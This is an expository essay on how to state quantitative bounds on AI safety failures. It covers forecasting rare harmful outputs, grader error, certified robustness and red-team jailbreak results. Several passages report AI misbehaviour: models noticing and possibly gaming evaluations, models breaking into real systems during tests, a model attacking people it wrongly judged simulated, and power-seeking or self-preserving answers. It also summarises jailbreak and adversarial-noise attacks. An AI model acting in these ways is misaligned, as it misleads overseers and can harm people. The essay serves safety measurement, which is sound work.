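A test that finds no failures is more informative if the tester also measures how close each query came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that the model shows the unwanted behaviour in response. A query that the model refuses 999 times out of 1,000 usually looks safe in a single test but has an elicitation probability of 0.1%.

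The largest of these probabilities determines much of the risk, and it tends to grow with the number of queries. Jones and colleagues find that its logarithm often shrinks toward zero by about the same factor each time the number of queries rises tenfold. They convert each probability p into the score −log(−log p). Under this pattern, the highest score rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of queries. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries in deployment.

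Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a probability of one in 10,000. The tenfold increase in queries has multiplied the exponent by two-thirds, from −6 to −4. If each further tenfold increase does the same, the exponent will be −2.67 for 10,000 queries and −1.78 for 100,000. The riskiest query in 100,000 would then elicit the behavior about 1.7% of the time, although no query in the test had a probability above one in 10,000.

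For their main experiment, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries asking for instructions to make each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They forecast from samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to deployments of 10,000 to 90,000, using four Anthropic models. To save computation, they usually measured the probability of one specific harmful answer rather than the probability of any harmful answer.

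The forecast of the largest probability was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% of the time for forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the misses were very large. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line fit.

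In a smaller experiment that came closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to 10,000 queries and checked them for a keyword that signals useful instructions. The forecasts had an average error of 0.17 orders of magnitude, and 75% of them were right about whether some query would succeed more than half the time. In another experiment, they used the method to predict how often different system prompts (the developer's standing instructions) would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. They caution that answers to such questions may not match behaviour in open-ended tasks.

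After 900 queries without a failure, the binomial limit is 0.33%, which allows about 300 failures in 90,000. A developer can use these forecasts to judge whether the real number is likely to be near zero or near 300. But the forecasts have no confidence level and are too low a third of the time, so they don't provide an upper limit. The experiments also reached at most a thousand times the test size, whereas Jones and colleagues note that deployed models process billions of queries a day. I would use the forecasts to decide where to test more, and base the stated bound only on the test results.

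### When the measured rate is wrong

The binomial limit holds for requests drawn in the same way as the test requests. If 1% of real requests are of a kind the tests left out, and the filter misses all of them, a failure rate of 0.1% in testing becomes about 1.1% in use. In the worst case, the untested share adds directly to the failure rate, and running more tests of the kinds already covered doesn't reduce that share. A limit of 1 in 1,000 is therefore safe only if far fewer than 1 in 1,000 real requests are of untested kinds.

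Simulators have this weakness because they only estimate how the real environment behaves. Tests in simulation may therefore underestimate the risk, as He and colleagues warn, but testing in the real world is expensive and dangerous. As a partial remedy, Levy and Perl suggest a monitor that detects when conditions have left the certified domain and switches to a safe fallback. A car, for example, could stop at the roadside in weather that the tests didn't cover. Jones and colleagues don't study changes of distribution, but they suggest drawing test queries from earlier use or from a small trial release.

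Reusing tests can also make the limit too low. Suppose the filter misses ten of 5,000 requests, and engineers adjust it until it catches all ten. A second run on the same requests finds no misses, and the formula gives a limit of 0.6 in 1,000. That limit is invalid because the engineers built the new version to pass those requests. Levy and Perl recommend a similar loop, in which developers retrain a failed system on its weak spots and apply for certification again. The loop is sound only if each attempt uses fresh samples and all attempts share a single allowance for error.

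A developer who wants 95% confidence over as many as 20 attempts can divide the 5% chance of error equally among them, allowing 0.25% for each. Each attempt then needs 5,989 clean tests for a limit of 1 in 1,000, only twice the usual number. Writing new requests for each attempt is the harder part.

Large test suites usually rely on another AI model to judge whether each test was a failure. If this grader detects only 80% of failures, showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 3,744 tests with no detected failure. The 80% figure also needs evidence. If a grader catches all of 20 known failures, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that it catches at least 86% of similar failures, and known failures may be easier to detect than unknown ones.

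AISI checked an automated monitor for cheating against examples that people had identified, and still treats its results as lower bounds on the number of cheating attempts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes an omission at an earlier stage, in the choice of which transcripts to search. The company searched about 141,000 test transcripts for cases in which its models had broken into real systems, and found three. A fourth was in a set of transcripts with internet access that the search had overlooked. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts then flagged 9.2 million for review by Claude and found no further case as serious. A failure rate based on the first search would have undercounted both the incidents and the transcripts.

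### Models that suspect a test

All these calculations assume that a system behaves the same way in a test as in use. Unlike a brake, a frontier model can often distinguish a test from real use. If it behaves better when it detects signs of a test, the measured failure rate will be too low, and a larger sample will make the estimate more precise without correcting this bias.

In December 2026 AISI published results from its pre-release tests of frontier models. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let a monitor catch an AI agent misbehaving are weakening. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add that some are weakening faster than they expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), in 96% of runs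 in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

Suppose a model passes 3,000 tests, but suspects it is being tested in 96% of them and never misbehaves when it does. If we assume it has no such suspicion in use, only the other 120 runs are evidence of how it will behave there, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.1% to about 2.5%. This bound may be too high, since a model that considers the possibility of a test may dismiss it or behave the same anyway. It may also be too low, since a model can recognise a test without writing that down, which would leave fewer than 120 informative runs.

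It matters how far a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour, but there is little evidence on this. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses an audit in which investigators looked for awareness of testing using interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity. In 43% of transcripts, they linked that awareness to a specific choice by Mythos 5.2. The figures for three other recent Claude models were 32–36%. cheema objects that Anthropic published little or nothing about whether those choices made the model look safer or less safe, or by how much. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as a limitation of its assessment that such awareness may be more common than the company believes.

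The effect can also run in the other direction. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, studied the incident behind the nine runs out of 43 by recreating the exercise in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating such failures as important evidence, although a developer might want to discount them as play-acting in a test. This is the right choice for an upper limit, because excluding the failures would mean lowering the limit because of the model's own mistaken reasoning.

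Evaluators can measure how much a test's realism affects the failure rate by running more and less realistic versions of the same tasks. If the rates differ, the higher one is the safer basis for a bound. They can also count failures in a random sample of real use, which removes the difference between test and deployment, but by then the failures have already happened. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests, simulated deployment, and monitoring during training and deployment. When even one failure would be unacceptable, evaluators can't wait to count failures in real use, so they have to base the bound on tests that the model may recognise.

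## Certifying how large an input change is safe

A classifier can meet a failure limit of 1 in 1,000 and still change its answer when somebody slightly alters one image, because a failure rate is an average over many inputs. Researchers showed in 2013 that changes too small for people to notice can have this effect on neural networks. A developer who says "small changes do not matter" claims only that there is some positive radius within which the label stays the same. That claim is nearly empty, because such a radius exists around almost every input. A certified radius gives the claim a number, as in "no change of size 0.5 or less, in straight-line distance, alters the label of this image".

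A certified radius can only be interpreted together with its measure of distance. Suppose a photograph has 150,528 colour values, the usual number for an image classifier's input, and each runs from 0 to 1. Straight-line distance, written ℓ2, is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 radius of 0.5 lets an attacker change one value by half its range, or all of them by about 0.0013, which is a third of one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. Another common measure, ℓ∞, is the largest change to any single value. An ℓ∞ radius of 0.5 would let the attacker turn any photograph into plain grey, so a classifier that labels two photographs differently could not have that radius for both.

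Each input also has its own radius. Developers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that the classifier both labels correctly and certifies at a given radius. Correctness has to be checked separately because a wrong label can be just as stable as a right one. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) reports that 70% of its test photographs from the ImageNet collection were certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14, but only 56% were both certified and labeled correctly.

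In use, the system receives an image that an attacker may already have altered. The alteration has not changed the label if it is no larger than the certified radius. For example, if the attacker moved the image by at most 0.5 and the system certifies a radius of 0.5 around the image it received, the original lies within that radius, so the system would give it the same label.

### Bounding a small network by hand

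One way to certify a radius is to calculate the lowest score that a network can give to any permitted input. Consider a toy filter that reads a single number x and has two hidden units, a and b:

a = max(0, x)

b = max(0, x − 1)

score = a − 2b + 0.5

The function max(0, …), called a ReLU, is a standard building block of neural networks. The filter flags the input as harmful if the score is above zero. For x = 0.5, a is 0.5, b is 0 and the score is 1, so the filter flags it. We want to prove that the filter still flags the input if x changes by up to 1.5, which means for every x from −1 to 2.

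Interval propagation computes a range for each unit in turn. Here a lies between 0 and 2, and b lies between 0 and 1. The lowest score these ranges allow is 0 − 2 + 0.5 = −1.5, at a = 0 and b = 1. This is below zero, so the proof fails. It fails because interval propagation treats a and b as independent, although both depend on x. They can't take these values together, because a = 0 requires x to be 0 or less and b = 1 requires x to be 2.

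Linear bounds keep track of x by placing each unit above or below a straight line:

- On this range, b is never above the line from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 2, which is (x + 1)/3.
- a is never below a line through zero with a slope between 0 and 1. We choose (2/3)x.

The score is therefore at least (2/3)x − (2/3)(x + 1) + 0.5. The x terms cancel, leaving about −0.17, which is much closer to zero but still not above it.

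We can fix this by splitting the problem at x = 0, where a changes its behaviour. If x is between −1 and 0, both units are 0 and the score is 0.5. If x is between 0 and 2, a is exactly x, and the upper bound line for b now runs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 2, so b is at most x/2. The score is therefore at least x − x + 0.5 = 0.5. The score is positive in both cases, so the filter has a certified radius of 1.5.

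| Method | Lowest score it allows at radius 1.5 | Radii it can certify |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | −1.5 | Below 0.75 |
| Linear bounds | −0.17 | Below about 1.31 |
| Linear bounds with one split | 0.5 | Below 2 |

No method can certify a radius of 2, because x = 2.5 has a score of exactly zero and the filter doesn't flag it. The cruder methods are still sound, because a loose bound never produces a false certificate, though it can leave a safe radius uncertified.

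Each split can double the number of cases, so a network with 30 undecided units could need about a billion. Verifiers reduce this number by splitting only where the linear bounds are too loose, a strategy called branch and bound. They also adjust the slopes of the lines to get the best bound, as we did by choosing 2/3.

### What the verification tools can solve

Researchers compare these tools in an annual contest, the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP). Each instance has a network, a claim about its outputs over a set of inputs, and a time limit. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, earns nothing if it runs out of time, and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that eight teams entered and one withdrew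 during the evaluation. The 2025 contest had 16 regular benchmarks and 9 extended ones, with networks ranging from about 100 parameters to 138 million.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound and runs on graphics processors. It solved 2,575 of the 2,699 regular instances, 1,493 by proof and 1,082 by counterexample. Two-fifths of the instances came from one benchmark of sentence filters with only 4,000 parameters each, so the overall success rate of 95% poorly predicts performance on larger networks. The table gives its results on six benchmarks. The vision transformer and VGG16 benchmarks were in the extended group.

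| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Proved | Refuted | Unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence filters (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-100) | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| Small photographs (Tiny ImageNet) | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
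| Full-size photographs (VGG16) | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

A network's size only partly determines how hard it is to certify. Some of the VGG16 instances let the attacker change only one pixel, so most of the network's units stay on or stay off under every allowed change. The vision transformers are about 2,000 times smaller, but they multiply computed values together, and linear bounds on products are loose. The vision transformer benchmark also excludes images that a simple method could certify or attack. Language models are transformers too, with many more layers than the two or three in this benchmark.

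Some claimed proofs in the contest were wrong. The benchmark SoundnessBench tests the tools, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to all 50 of its claims. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, reported 12 of the 50 as proved, and CORA reported 18. The main scoring accepted these proofs because the same counterexample can succeed on one computer and fail on another that rounds numbers differently. When the organisers allowed a tolerance of one millionth, they counted all 30 as errors. A certificate for a borderline case should therefore specify the hardware and rounding it covers.

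SobolBox, another entrant, looks for violations by sampling inputs and reports a claim as true if it finds none. On the sentence filters, the organisers accepted 795 of its "true" verdicts in the main scoring, but 382 of these failed once they allowed the tolerance. A counterexample is easy to check by running the network once, but tools currently provide nothing that lets an outsider check a verdict of "proved". Kaulen and colleagues list requiring tools to produce checkable proofs as a long-term goal.

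The contest continued in 2026 at a symposium that *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* (Wooding, 2026) announced for 24–25 July in Lisbon. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same approach, with standard file formats and organisers who run every tool themselves.

### Randomized smoothing

The other main method needs no access to a network's internals, so it works for much larger models. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter gave its standard form in 2019. Instead of certifying the original classifier, randomized smoothing builds a new one that takes a vote:

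1. Make many copies of the image and add random noise to every colour value, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation σ.
2. Ask the original classifier to label each copy, and return the most common label.
3. From the votes, calculate a lower confidence bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets this label, using the binomial limit from the section on failure rates.
4. If p is above one half, certify the radius R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

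Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse function. For example, 99% of the curve lies below the point 2.33 standard deviations above the mean, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the certified ℓ2 radius is 1.16.

The proof considers an attacker who moves the image by a distance r. The noisy copies around the original image form a cloud, and those around the altered image form the same cloud moved by r. The two clouds overlap heavily, so the votes can't change much. The main intuition, according to *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025), is that a small change can alter the original classifier's answer arbitrarily but can't alter a whole distribution much.

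The classifier gives the winning label to some region of the space of images, and we know only that this region contains a share p of the first cloud. To get the exact radius, we need the worst case, which is the region that loses the most when the cloud moves. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a standard result from statistics, shows that this region has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's movement, and that the cloud moves towards that boundary. Only the position along the line of movement then matters, so the problem is one-dimensional.

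The region contains a share p of the cloud when its boundary lies σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the original image. After the move, the centre of the cloud is σ·Φ⁻¹(p) − r from the boundary, so the label's share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ). This share stays above one half as long as r is less than σ·Φ⁻¹(p). In the example with p = 0.99, a move of 1 leaves the share at 63% or more, so the label still has the majority.

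The guarantee depends on p, which depends on the number of samples. Even if every copy gets the same label, n samples support a bound of only α^(1/n), where α is the permitted chance of error. The table uses σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001.

| Copies, all with the same label | Lower bound p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93.3% | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 99.31% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 1.91 |

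The sampling budget therefore limits the radius that can be certified, however stable the classifier is. Changing every colour value of a full-size photograph by one step out of 255 is an ℓ2 change of 1.52. A hundred samples can never certify a change that large, but 10,000 barely can. Each tenfold increase in samples adds less to the radius than the one before, and certifying a radius of 3 would take about seven billion samples.

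A developer can also raise the cap by using more noise, since doubling σ doubles the radius for the same p. But more noise also makes the image harder to classify. With σ = 0.5, Zargarbashi and colleagues measured a certified accuracy on ImageNet of 60% at radius 0, 48% at 0.5 and 41% at 0.75, using a standard network that its developers had trained on noisy images. The method barely works without such training. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) reported certified accuracies at radius 0 on ImageNet of 56.5% with noise training and 0.4% without it.

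Unlike a proof by linear bounds, each certificate has a small chance of being wrong. With α = 0.001, a developer who certifies 50,000 images should allow for up to 50 false certificates on average. The certificate also covers only the voting classifier, so a company that deploys the original network instead, to save time, has no guarantee for that network.

### The cost of smoothing and attempts to cut it

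The vote takes so long that it is tempting to skip it. *RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) cites a time of about 110 seconds to certify one ImageNet image with 100,000 samples on a single graphics processor of the time. That is too slow for a car's camera system to check its reading of a road sign while driving. At the same rate, 50,000 images would take more than 1,500 hours, and the seven billion samples needed for a radius of 3 would take about three months for one image.

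Some ways to reduce computation keep the guarantee valid. A developer can take fewer samples and accept a smaller radius. Václav Voráček's 2024 method stops sampling early on easy images, and its confidence bounds remain valid whenever it stops. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, it cut the time per ImageNet image from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds with almost no loss of certified accuracy. A developer can also use a network whose design limits how fast its output can change, so a single run gives a certificate without sampling. Zargarbashi and colleagues quote a certified accuracy of 41.2% for the best such network at radius 0.14, compared with 56.1% for smoothing.

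Three methods from 2026 save much more computation, but each weakens the guarantee. Park and colleagues train a second network, the surrogate, to predict the vote from the clean image. On a separate set of calibration images, they measure how far its predictions exceed reliable lower bounds from real votes, then subtract a safety margin from every later prediction. One run of the surrogate then replaces 10,000 runs of the original network. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell from 70.9% to 70.3%. Including preparation, the method uses less total computation than full sampling after about 50,000 to 100,000 images.

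RRISE gives no guarantee for individual inputs. Its margin is large enough for a stated share of images like the calibration ones, which is only 75% in the main experiments. The ordinary smoothing in the comparison used the same loose setting, so the accuracies are comparable, but few people would accept a one-in-four chance of error in a safety certificate. The theorem also assumes that new images come from the same source as the calibration images, so the surrogate's label has no guarantee for an image that an attacker has already altered.

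Zargarbashi and colleagues' method, ProxC, addresses that problem by adding noise during calibration and using the smoothing formula to extend the guarantee to altered images, provided that the originals resemble the calibration set. It guarantees that, on average, at most 5% of future images are false approvals, in which an attacker changes the label and the system still certifies the image. At radius 0.14 on ImageNet, ProxC needed 51 runs of the network instead of 2,000, with 50 to choose the label and one to decide whether to certify it. The share of images with a certificate fell from 70% to 56%, and the measured rate of false approvals was 2.3%.

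The error rate can exceed 5% for some classes of image even when the average does not, as with the filter that misses one kind of weapon. Zargarbashi and colleagues suggest using ProxC where a limited number of errors is tolerable, such as in auditing large datasets. They also offer a safer option that runs the full vote whenever ProxC rejects an image. This restores the share of certified images, but it still needs 829 runs on average and does not remove the false approvals.

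The method of Lin and colleagues weakens the guarantee the most. It samples from a simple approximation of the network near each image, which reduces the time per ImageNet image from 123.5 to 10.8 seconds. The confidence bound then covers the error from sampling the approximation, but not the difference between the approximation and the network. Lin and colleagues treat the network as linear near the image and its scores under noise as following a bell curve, then replace the bell curve with a distribution that is easier to sample from. A theorem in the paper limits the error of this replacement to a constant times the spread of the scores, plus smaller terms, but proves only that such a constant exists, without giving its value. The theorem doesn't cover the error from treating the network as linear, and the certification procedure subtracts nothing for either error.

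The paper's results suggest that the approximation is far from the real network. For a CIFAR-10 network trained without noise, the new method gives a certified accuracy of 85.4% at radius 0. Ordinary smoothing of a network trained without noise, with the same σ, gives 8.4%. With 100,000 samples, ordinary smoothing measures the vote almost exactly, so it would have found a stable majority for most images if there were one. The 85.4% figure therefore can't describe the real network's vote under noise.

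### Models that read images and write text

Smoothing needs a vote among a few labels, but a chatbot can word the same refusal in thousands of ways. Seferis and colleagues solve this by using a second language model, the judge, to label each answer harmful or harmless. They add noise to the image that accompanies the request and keep the text fixed. For a robot, the possible commands can serve as labels directly.

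The method was tested on LLaVA 1.6, an open model that reads images and text, against an attack published by other researchers in 2024. The attack sends a harmful request with an image containing noise chosen to make the model comply. A certificate guarantees that no such noise within the radius can turn a majority of harmless answers into a majority of harmful ones.

With σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001, the average radius from 100 samples was about half that from 10,000 samples, close to the ratio of 0.75 to 1.60 in the table above. On four graphics processors, 100 samples took 2.8 seconds and 1,000 took about 38. The average radius with 10,000 samples was similar to that of ordinary image classifiers. Some requests got no certificate because the model mostly gave harmful answers even without an attack. Seferis and colleagues show that a few samples are enough to recognise these cases and avoid a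 pointless calculation.

Their theorem allows for mistakes by the judge. If the judge gives the wrong verdict on a share ε of answers, and p is the true share of harmless answers, the judge will call a share q = p(1 − ε) + (1 − p)ε of them harmless. Solving for p gives

p = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

If q is above one half and ε is below one half, p is at least as large as q. A developer could then use q in the radius formula without knowing how good the judge is.

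This works only if the judge makes both kinds of mistake equally often. Suppose the model gives harmless answers to 45% of the noisy copies, and the judge recognises all of these but also passes one in five of the harmful answers. It then calls 45% + 11% = 56% of the answers harmless. With enough samples, the system would issue a certificate even though 55% of the answers are harmful and the judge's overall error rate is only 11%. The certificate always establishes that the judge's majority verdict is stable, but a developer has to measure separately how many harmful answers the judge passes.

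The certificate also covers only the majority vote. Near the edge of the radius, a chatbot that generates one answer to one noisy image could give a harmful answer almost half the time without violating the certificate. The guarantee applies only if the system collects the votes and refuses when the majority refuses.

### Certificates for text

Researchers cannot add a small amount of Gaussian noise to a word, and Seferis and colleagues describe choosing a suitable noise for prompts as an open problem. For short-text classifiers, researchers have found two substitutes.

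One method is to delete tokens at random. Suppose a classifier votes on many copies of a text, and each token in each copy is deleted independently with 90% probability. If an attacker inserts three tokens, all three are deleted from 0.9³, or 73%, of the copies, which then look just like copies of the original text. A label that wins at least 69% of the vote on the original text therefore keeps a majority. If the attacker inserts seven tokens, all seven are deleted from only 48% of the copies, so this argument can't certify a change of that size even if the original vote is unanimous.

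Zargarbashi and colleagues applied CERT-ED, a published certificate of this general type, to a RoBERTa language model that sorts news articles into four topics. The radius is the number of edits to the text. They tested their method, which needs less computation, only on insertions.

| Tokens changed | Texts certified by the full vote | Texts certified by ProxC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.3% | 70.7% |
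| 2 | 77.9% | 45.2% |
| 3 | 61.8% | 23.9% |
| 4 | 38.8% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 14.6% | 4.5% |

The other substitute converts a sentence into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and certifies a region of these numbers. The VNN-COMP benchmark for sentence filters uses this approach. For each sentence, its designers produced variants with misspellings, changed words and new phrasings from a language model. They drew the smallest box that contained the embeddings of all the variants, and the tools had to prove that the filter gives every point in the box the same label. The winning tool proved this for 433 of 1,080 boxes and disproved it for the other 647.

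Both outcomes are harder to interpret than for images. A counterexample is a point in the box that may not be the embedding of any sentence. A proof covers every sentence whose embedding falls inside the box, but it doesn't show how likely a new paraphrase is to fall there. The networks are also tiny, and the guarantee doesn't cover the much larger model that computes the embeddings.

These certificates cover classifiers, which could screen requests to a larger system, but they don't limit what a chatbot writes in reply to an altered prompt.

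### Attackers who are not limited to small changes

The main objection to these certificates is that real attackers don't have to stay within a small distance. Someone who wants a forbidden answer from a chatbot can rewrite the whole request, translate it or put it into Morse code, changing every token. Similarly, a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, looks the same to a person after a shift of one pixel, but every colour value changes from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0. In a full-size image, that is an ℓ2 distance of 388, far beyond the largest radius in the smoothing table, which is 1.91.

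A small change to an input can also change which label is correct. "How do I defuse this bomb?" and "How do I build this bomb?" differ by one word. A filter with a certified radius of one word substitution around the first question has to give both questions the same label, so it will be wrong about one of them. A larger certified radius is an improvement only if every input inside it should get the same label.

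Seferis and colleagues concede that the distances in current certificates can't capture every way of changing an input. One response is to choose a measure that fits the threat. MetaRoom, a VNN-COMP benchmark, tests whether a robot's vision system still recognises an object when the camera moves or turns. The winning tool proved 94 of 100 such claims and refuted five. But the movements were tiny, such as a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees, far smaller than the shaking of a moving robot. The benchmark represents each movement as a separate range of values for each pixel. These ranges also allow many images that the camera could never take, which makes the claims harder to prove than necessary.

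The objection has little force when the inputs are physical quantities. The collision-avoidance networks in ACAS Xu take five numbers as input, such as the distance and speed of another aircraft, and a claim can cover every value in a given range. Another benchmark, cersyve, goes further and tests whether a safety condition holds for a controller in every state within fixed limits. Its systems have two to six state variables, and α,β-CROWN settled all 12 claims, proving six and refuting six. Such a proof covers the whole operational domain, so it doesn't matter whether a dangerous state is close to an ordinary one.

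Attackers can also use small changes, as the noise that made LLaVA comply shows. Researchers have broken most defences without proofs by using stronger attacks. A certificate rules out attacks that use small changes within its radius, including any invented later. It also helps when attackers have a reason to keep their changes small, for instance because a person will look at the image before the system does.

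None of these replies helps much with an ordinary chatbot, where the attacker writes the entire prompt and nobody checks whether it resembles a harmless original. A certificate for five inserted tokens doesn't restrict an attacker who can type 500. The developer can still count how many attempts such an attacker needs and state a bound on that number.

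## Stating how much effort a safeguard withstands

Cryptographers have two ways to state how much work an attacker needs to do. One is an asymptotic guarantee, which applies to keys that are long enough. If the attacker's running time grows only as a fixed power of the key length, the chance of success shrinks towards zero faster than 1 divided by any such power. The guarantee doesn't include a minimum key length. Suppose the best attack on a cipher with an n-bit key takes 2^(n/10) steps. The cipher is asymptotically secure because the number of steps grows exponentially with n, but attacking a 128-bit key takes only about 7,000 steps.

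Concrete security instead gives the attacker's time, number of queries and chance of success for the key in use. *A Concrete Security Treatment of Symmetric Encryption* (Bellare, Desai and colleagues, 1997) compares four definitions of secure encryption this way. The four are asymptotically equivalent, but some give weaker concrete guarantees than others. Suppose switching from one definition to another multiplies the limit on the attacker's chance of success by the number of messages, a factor that asymptotic analysis ignores. After a million messages, a limit of one in a billion becomes one in a thousand.

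### A worked example

DES, a former US encryption standard, encrypts blocks of 64 bits. CBC, a common way to encrypt longer messages, combines each block with the previous encrypted block before encrypting it. If two encrypted blocks match, an attacker can learn how the two original blocks differ. Among b blocks there are about b²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 2^−64, so the union bound limits the chance of any match to about b²/2^65.

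With 64-bit blocks, the limit is one in 34 million after 8 megabytes (about a million blocks) under one key, and one half after 34 gigabytes. With the 128-bit blocks of the newer standard, AES, it is still below one in 100 billion billion after 34 gigabytes. Bellare and colleagues prove in the full version of their paper that the bounds for CBC are tight, meaning that known attacks match them.

The complete bound adds the chance that the attacker breaks the block cipher itself in the time available. DES has 56-bit keys, so a thousand machines that each try a billion keys per second can test them all in 20 hours. Nobody has proved that AES resists every attack faster than trying all the keys. Cryptographers assume it does because years of public attempts have failed, so even a concrete security bound depends partly on the failure of the attacks people have tried.

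### Attacks that exist but nobody knows

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint, for example 256 bits long. It is useful for detecting altered files only if people can't find a collision, meaning two different files with the same fingerprint. Collisions must exist, because there are more possible files than fingerprints. For any collision, there is a short program that prints the two files, so the claim "no fast program outputs a collision" is false for every such hash function. Rogaway (2006) points out in *Formalizing Human Ignorance* that people may be unable to write this program down, even though it exists.

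The false claim also doesn't address what users want to know, which is how hard it is to find a collision. With a 256-bit fingerprint, the best general search hashes about 2^128 files, which would take 11 trillion years at a billion billion files per second. The short program doesn't help an attacker who has no way to find it. According to *A footnote on collision-resistance*, calling the hash function SHA512 "collision resistant" means that no human being knows the algorithm that outputs a collision.

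The usual fix is to define security for a large family of hash functions, with a random key selecting one, so that a program containing a collision for one key fails for most others. But Pomcor's *Mapping a Formal Definition of Collision Resistance to Existing Implementations* argues that the asymptotic version of this definition needs keys of unbounded length and doesn't fit a fixed function such as SHA256.

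Rogaway keeps the hash function fixed and changes the theorem. For a digital signature scheme that uses the function, the theorem "If no program finds collisions quickly, the scheme is secure" guarantees nothing, because its premise is false. Rogaway proposes that the theorem instead give an explicit procedure for turning any attack on the scheme into a collision. If the procedure runs the attack once and adds a second of work, anyone with a one-hour attack can produce a collision in an hour and a second. So nobody knows a one-hour attack unless someone knows how to find a collision in that time.

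### What red teams found

A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to answer requests that its safeguards should block, and a universal jailbreak works across many such requests. Testing can't confirm that a model has no universal jailbreak, and such a claim is probably false. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that AISI's testers had broken every system they tested.

A developer can instead claim that 30 testers, each with ordinary user access and 40 hours, found no universal jailbreak in version 3.2 during March. An auditor can check the logs and repeat the exercise. Like Rogaway's theorem, this claim is about what people know how to do, and it remains true even if somebody finds a jailbreak in April.

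Published figures differ in the attackers, the target and the measure of effort. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) covers two public tests of filters meant to block requests about weapons, and its *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* covers the filters' successor. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports a result from AISI. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI estimates what a universal jailbreak would cost an attacker who uses its automated toolkit.

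| Safeguard | Effort | Universal jailbreak found |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prototype filters | 183 people, over 3,000 hours | None |
| Anthropic's improved filters, February 2025 | 339 people, about 3,700 hours | One |
| Anthropic's next generation, 2026 | Over 1,700 hours, 198,000 attempts | None |
| GPT-5.5, cyber requests | Six hours by AISI | One |
| Grok 4.5 | $58 with FAR.AI's toolkit | Yes |
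| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Under $300 with FAR.AI's toolkit | Yes |
| Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | Up to about $14,000 with FAR.AI's toolkit | None |

The first two rows show how little can be concluded from a test that finds no universal jailbreak. If universal jailbreaks turned up at a constant rate, 3,000 hours without one would support an upper limit of one per 1,000 hours at 95% confidence. The single success in the next 3,700 hours is well within that limit. The two tests also used different filters, because Anthropic had changed them after the prototype refused too many harmless requests. In the second test, an automated grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal use it could have responded to the attacks.

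Total hours don't show how long each person tried. The 183 participants averaged about 16 hours, so their results are weak evidence about someone prepared to spend 500. Counting people instead of hours gives a bound more like the one in the earlier filter claim. If 183 attackers all fail, we can be 95% confident that at most 1.6% of similar attackers would succeed with similar effort. But even 1% of a thousand attackers is ten people, and if one of them makes the jailbreak public, others can use it.

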